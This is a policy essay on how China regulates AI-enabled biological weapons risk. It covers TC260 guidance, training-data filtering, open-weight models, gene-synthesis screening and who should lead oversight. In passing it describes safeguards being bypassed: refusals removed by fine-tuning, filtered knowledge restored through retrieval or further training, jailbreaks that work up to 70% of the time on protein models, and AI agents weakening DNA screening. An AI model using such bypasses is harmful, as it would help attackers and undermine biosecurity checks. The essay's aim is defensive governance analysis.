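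On 15 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China takes all AI risks seriously and works to prevent misuse, and pointed to the framework published the day before, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). Guo did not assess the biological risk itself. The answer suggests that the ministry sees TC260's guidance as part of China's response to biological misuse, although TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and the ministry handles the Biological Weapons Convention.

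### How the binding rules compare

China's binding AI rules are less specific about biological weapons than TC260's guidance. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article took effect in January 2026 and commits the state to supporting AI research and improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explained that the article creates no binding duties for developers, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* noted that it gives later AI regulations a basis in statute. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both included AI legislation, but it has not published an official draft of a general AI law.

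In 2023, the CAC and six other departments issued stricter rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures prohibit content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. This prohibition could well cover instructions for a biological attack, but the measures contain no rule specifically on weapons knowledge.

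The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. They therefore do not cover a biological design tool that an institute keeps for its own scientists, however powerful the tool is. The Biosecurity Law's duties on research matter more for such a tool.

TC260's technical documents connect the measures to companies' daily work. In February 2024, seven months before Framework 1.0, the committee published basic security requirements that providers use for their assessments. In these requirements, the committee told providers to pay attention to the danger that people could use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, and to be cautious about models that can deceive people or copy themselves.

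That instruction appears among the general provisions and has no test attached. The detailed requirements, with their question banks and minimum refusal rates, cover a list of 31 risks, mostly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of individual rights. Biological weapons are not on the list, so a provider could probably pass the whole assessment without asking its model any questions about pathogens. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

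TC260 could fix this fairly easily by adding biological misuse to the list of tested risks and having biosecurity specialists write the test questions. It had at least begun to plan for advanced risks by early 2025, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that plans for technical standards included them.

### Whether leaving out dangerous data works

TC260's most concrete safeguard against biological misuse is excluding sensitive data from training. Most other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain questions or monitoring how customers use it, leave the sensitive information in the model. Excluding the data should keep that information out, so a user who gets past the model's refusals obtains little of value.

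The best evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), which trained several language models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, far longer than models protected by other methods. Filtering did not measurably worsen their unrelated abilities. However, these models were small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out more of the missing material from the ordinary science left in its training data.

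China has many open-weight models, and fewer safeguards work on them. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers five current safeguards: filtering data before training, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control and tests before release. Monitoring and access control work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests. Developers of open models therefore rely mainly on filtering data and on tests whose results could lead them not to release a model.

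Filtering still has a serious weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. This is the retrieval problem that TC260 described in Framework 2.0. A company that runs its own service can limit which documents the model retrieves, but someone running an open-weight model can connect it to any source. A determined group with money and expertise could also keep training the model for longer than the researchers did. Filtering therefore offers more protection against a novice than against a capable organisation.

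The measure is harder to apply to biological design tools, which learn from genetic and protein sequences, many of them in public databases. The developers of Evo 2, an American open-weight model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viral sequences. The exclusion still raised the effort and skill needed to gain that ability, but it did not make the model permanently safe.

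Filtering out data on dangerous viruses also hinders research, because scientists use this data to design vaccines, develop tests and predict which new variants will spread. A tool that has learned nothing about these viruses will be of little help in an epidemic, and protection against epidemics is a central purpose of China's Biosecurity Law. The finding that filtering left unrelated abilities intact does little to address this problem, since virologists need abilities related to these viruses.

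A sensible compromise would be to strictly filter the training data of general-purpose models, since few of their users need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and to give approved scientists controlled access to specialised models trained on fuller data. TC260's guidance does not rule this out, but its instruction to exclude "sensitive data" is too vague for a company to know what to remove. A company could filter too little for the measure to work, or so much that it removes ordinary microbiology. Outsiders would have trouble noticing either mistake because developers rarely publish their training data.

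## Who acts when an AI system creates a biological risk

Neither the Biosecurity Law nor China's AI rules put a single body in charge of AI-enabled biological risk. Who has to act depends on where the danger appears, as three hypothetical cases illustrate.

### A public chatbot asked for weapons knowledge

If a public chatbot gives someone in China useful advice on a biological weapon, the Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to the company that runs the chatbot, and the CAC leads enforcement. The company must file its algorithms with the central CAC and the generative service with the CAC's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. When the company finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also restrict or cut off anyone who uses the service to break the law.

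These duties are binding but vague about biology. TC260's list of risks to test leaves out biological weapons, so the company could argue that it had passed its security assessment and done everything the regulator asked.

The measures rely mainly on other laws for fines. Where those laws set none, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for companies and 1 million yuan for the staff responsible when a failure to protect network security has especially serious consequences, according to *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng (2026). That penalty would be better suited to a case where a model was stolen than to one where a chatbot gave a dangerous answer.

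Victims of an attack could also sue. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion under which liability for harm from AI generally depends on fault. Judges are to consider how the system was used, how autonomous it was and how transparent the technology is. A victim might argue that the company was at fault for never testing its model on biology. But Zou noted that courts still have to work out, case by case, what autonomy and transparency mean.

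The user is a matter for the police, because of the Biosecurity Law's weapons ban.

It is less clear which authorities would learn of the incident. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines on AI emergencies, which sort incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grade them on four levels. They call for companies to notify regulators of significant incidents but do not mention biological misuse, according to Concordia AI. The Biosecurity Law has its own reporting system. A company would probably report to the CAC, and whether the health authorities learned of the incident would depend on cooperation between them and the CAC.

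If the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, there is no service provider to file anything, watch for misuse or cut off access. Only the rules on the user's own conduct still apply.

### A university that publishes an open-weight design tool

In the second case, a university trains a biological design tool and posts its parameters online. China's AI rules mostly do not apply. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two unofficial model AI laws, wrote in *Science* that the rules focus on companies providing services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. Concordia AI reported that the group still wanted "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models because of the "extreme risks" of misuse.

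The most relevant binding rule is the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023. The Measures took effect that December and require institutions working in life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must approve such projects before they start.

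The measures also list seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts. Some are biological, such as creating new species that could greatly affect human health or the environment. Others concern AI, such as algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where people's safety is at stake. None covers AI that designs biological material, so the tool would probably get only the university's own review. That review is mandatory, but the committee decides how much attention to give to weapons. The measures leave penalties largely to other laws.

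A committee that took misuse seriously could ask for safety tests and safer training methods before approving a release, although the measures don't require it to. Both already exist for protein models. Researchers at Peking University and other institutions built a test from 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Attempts to get round the models' safeguards succeeded up to 70% of the time, according to Concordia AI. A team at Zhejiang University developed a training method that makes protein models less likely to produce harmful designs without making them less useful.

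If training the tool counts as biotechnology research, the Biosecurity Law's risk classification also applies, with fines of up to 2 million yuan for serious breaches of the safety norms. But no rule clearly requires anyone outside the university to approve publishing the parameters. AI export controls introduced in 2026 have not changed this, and Concordia AI judged in October that they were "not the end of open weight".

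### A gene-synthesis company that receives an AI-designed order

In the third case, a gene-synthesis company, which makes DNA to order, receives a sequence that a customer designed with AI and that could be dangerous. Screening would mean checking both the sequence and the customer before making the DNA.

China appears to have no binding rule that requires screening of DNA orders. The Biosecurity Law's closest provision, the control list in Article 39, places a duty on the buyer and may not cover DNA fragments. China's arms control association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative have jointly called for mandatory screening, which also suggests that no general duty exists.

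Some gene synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily. GenScript, a large supplier with major operations in China, belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check sequences and customers. A customer whom a member turns away can still try a supplier outside the consortium.

Orders from abroad face stricter rules than domestic ones. China's export controls on dual-use items cover genetic material from listed pathogens, so a company needs a licence from the commerce ministry to ship it and has to know what it is making. On a domestic order, the company breaks the weapons ban if it knowingly helps a customer obtain a weapon. A company that never looked at the sequence is much harder to punish, so the ban favours companies that don't check.

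AI also makes screening less dependable. A July 2026 study by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University found that AI agents can weaken existing biosecurity checks on synthetic DNA, according to OECD's *AI Language Models Enable Biosecurity Risks by Lowering DNA Synthesis Barriers*. A screening rule would therefore need regular updates, which a ministry could make more easily than the legislature.

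### What officials indicated in September 2026

When the foreign ministry answered a question about AI and biological weapons on 15 September, it pointed to Framework 3.0 but did not name the Biosecurity Law. The full text, which Yicai published, mentioned improving "laws and regulations" only in general terms.

The state security minister, Chen Yixin, had published an article on AI two days earlier in *China Cyberspace*, a CAC magazine. Chen listed six risks, which 金融界 summarised as threats to political security, cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, technological monopoly, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. None is biological. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the creation of weapons among the ministry's concerns but does not single out biological weapons.

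According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, with closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and an early-warning supervision platform. The passage on legislation, quoted in Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, called for full use of the Cybersecurity Law and the Counter-Espionage Law and for faster work on AI-specific laws. It did not name the Biosecurity Law either. An article for a cybersecurity magazine would naturally emphasise those subjects, so the omission is only modest evidence about the ministry's priorities.

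Older Party documents make a similar division. In November 2021 the Politburo listed biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security as separate fields, and a later Party plenum put AI safety supervision alongside cybersecurity, according to 中国网信's *智启新潮护安澜* (2026). The CAC's enforcement has also focused on risks other than biological ones. Its four-month campaign against AI abuses in 2026 added data poisoning, digital humans and AI agents to its targets, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026).

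Some Chinese scholars connect AI governance and biosecurity. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a March 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the military law specialist Li Qiang included the Biosecurity Law in the legal framework against AI misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups. But Li's examples of AI regulators were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the public security ministry. The CAC is therefore the most likely body to lead the response to a dangerous model, although no official has publicly given it that role for biology.

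### Who tests Chinese models for biological risk

Research organisations have done the most detailed public testing. Shanghai AI Lab, which chairs TC260's AI safety group, published a risk analysis in 2025 covering seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. The analysis used two thresholds from a framework the lab developed with Concordia AI. A model that crosses the "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the "red line", which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

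None of the Chinese and foreign models in the analysis crossed a red line. But for biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of them were already in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed study. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the result is weak evidence about the safety of models released in late 2026.

Concordia AI runs the other main programme, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from leading Chinese and foreign developers. Its risk index accounts for both a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, in an early set of results, the highest biological index recorded so far had risen 38% in a year, compared with 31% for cyberattacks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the riskiest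 model in each area, which is reasonable for biological weapons because an attacker needs only one model. The American GPT and Claude families scored consistently low, while scores for the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose early and later fell in some areas.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and its August update found that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The August findings are much more worrying, but the headline result is not specific to biology and should not be compared directly with the earlier 38%, since the new version may measure risk differently.

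Both programmes must decide what to measure. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous questions is useful for a chatbot that a company controls. For an open-weight model, it matters more how much the model could help someone once its refusals are removed. Xiao Qian of CISS raised the question of how to measure the real help a model gives its users in CISS's *AI × Bio* (2026), a podcast with Xu Jia, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab.

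Neither programme has regulatory power. If Shanghai AI Lab found that a model had crossed its red line, the developer would have no legal duty to stop, and the CAC would have no specific duty to intervene.

### What developers do before releasing a model

According to Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, 17 Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices for carrying out such commitments, including how they structure their safety teams, simulate attacks on models and plan for emergencies. The disclosures at least let outsiders compare companies. But Li's examples of what individual companies do mainly concern fake content, labelling, training data and unauthorised apps, and none concerns weapons.

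Z.ai, a Chinese developer, provided the clearest recent example of caution over an open-weight model. In August 2026 it postponed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed the release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and worked with vetted security partners during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

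This kind of delay helps more with cybersecurity than with biology. Defenders can use two weeks to find and repair software flaws, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. For a model with dangerous biological abilities, a short delay would help mainly if the developer were willing to cancel the release after bad test results.

Xiao proposed a stricter approach in the CISS collection. Developers would decide what to release based on a model's abilities. General reasoning could remain open, but models with a proven ability to assist with CBRN weapons would be restricted. Developers would also bring in biosecurity experts before publishing parameters and widen access in stages. Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, wanted the government to ensure that Chinese developers remain responsible for their open models after release. That would be difficult once copies are in circulation,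 so safety would still depend mainly on the decision to publish.

### Who should lead

The case for AI regulators is that they can act early. The CAC already receives filings from chatbot companies and can suspend a service, whereas a health inspector usually has nothing to inspect until someone has a sample or a laboratory. According to Legal 500, one academic proposal, a model AI law drafted in a project led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licenses for high-risk AI activities. Licensing could bring the university's design tool under outside review. The regulator would still need biologists to identify dangerous tools, and strict licensing could slow much harmless research.

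Biosecurity agencies have that expertise, and their controls work whatever model someone used, including a foreign one or a copy with its safeguards removed. In the CISS collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University argued that AI-assisted biological design becomes highly dangerous only when combined with other weaknesses, such as poor laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders. If so, stricter control of DNA synthesis and laboratories would reduce the danger even when model safeguards fail. But the gene-synthesis case shows that the physical controls also have a serious gap, and biosecurity agencies have little experience testing AI models.

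The CISS podcast covered whether safeguards belong at the model, the tool that applies it, DNA synthesis or the laboratory, as well as safety across the whole chain. Its guests were Xu and Bao Yuhan, a lecturer at Beijing Foreign Studies University who helps run the responsible-research programme of iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Safeguards at several stages make sense because each stage catches different people. A chatbot's refusal may stop a novice who would never have reached a laboratory, and screening may stop someone skilled enough not to need a chatbot.

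Agencies that share responsibility can also end up waiting for one another to act. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University warned in the CISS collection that misuse often combines open models, commercial platforms and anonymous communities, which makes it hard to decide who was responsible at each step. China could reduce this problem by naming a lead agency for each stage. The CAC could lead on general-purpose models, the science ministry on design tools, and the health commission on DNA synthesis and human pathogens. All three could be required to pass warnings to one another.

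A more ambitious option is a central inter-ministerial committee, which could settle disputes between ministries and set one standard for dangerous abilities. *China's biosafety/biosecurity governance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the debate over redesigning the country's biosecurity system, and such a committee is one of the ideas in that debate. The main objection is that China already has a coordination mechanism for biosecurity, and a second body could duplicate its work or make responsibility even less clear. A committee would also need the power to make ministries act and staff who understand AI, or it would become another place to exchange reports. Adding the CAC to the existing mechanism would be quicker, and the Biosecurity Law's open-ended list of members probably allows it. China would still need a separate rule to require screening.
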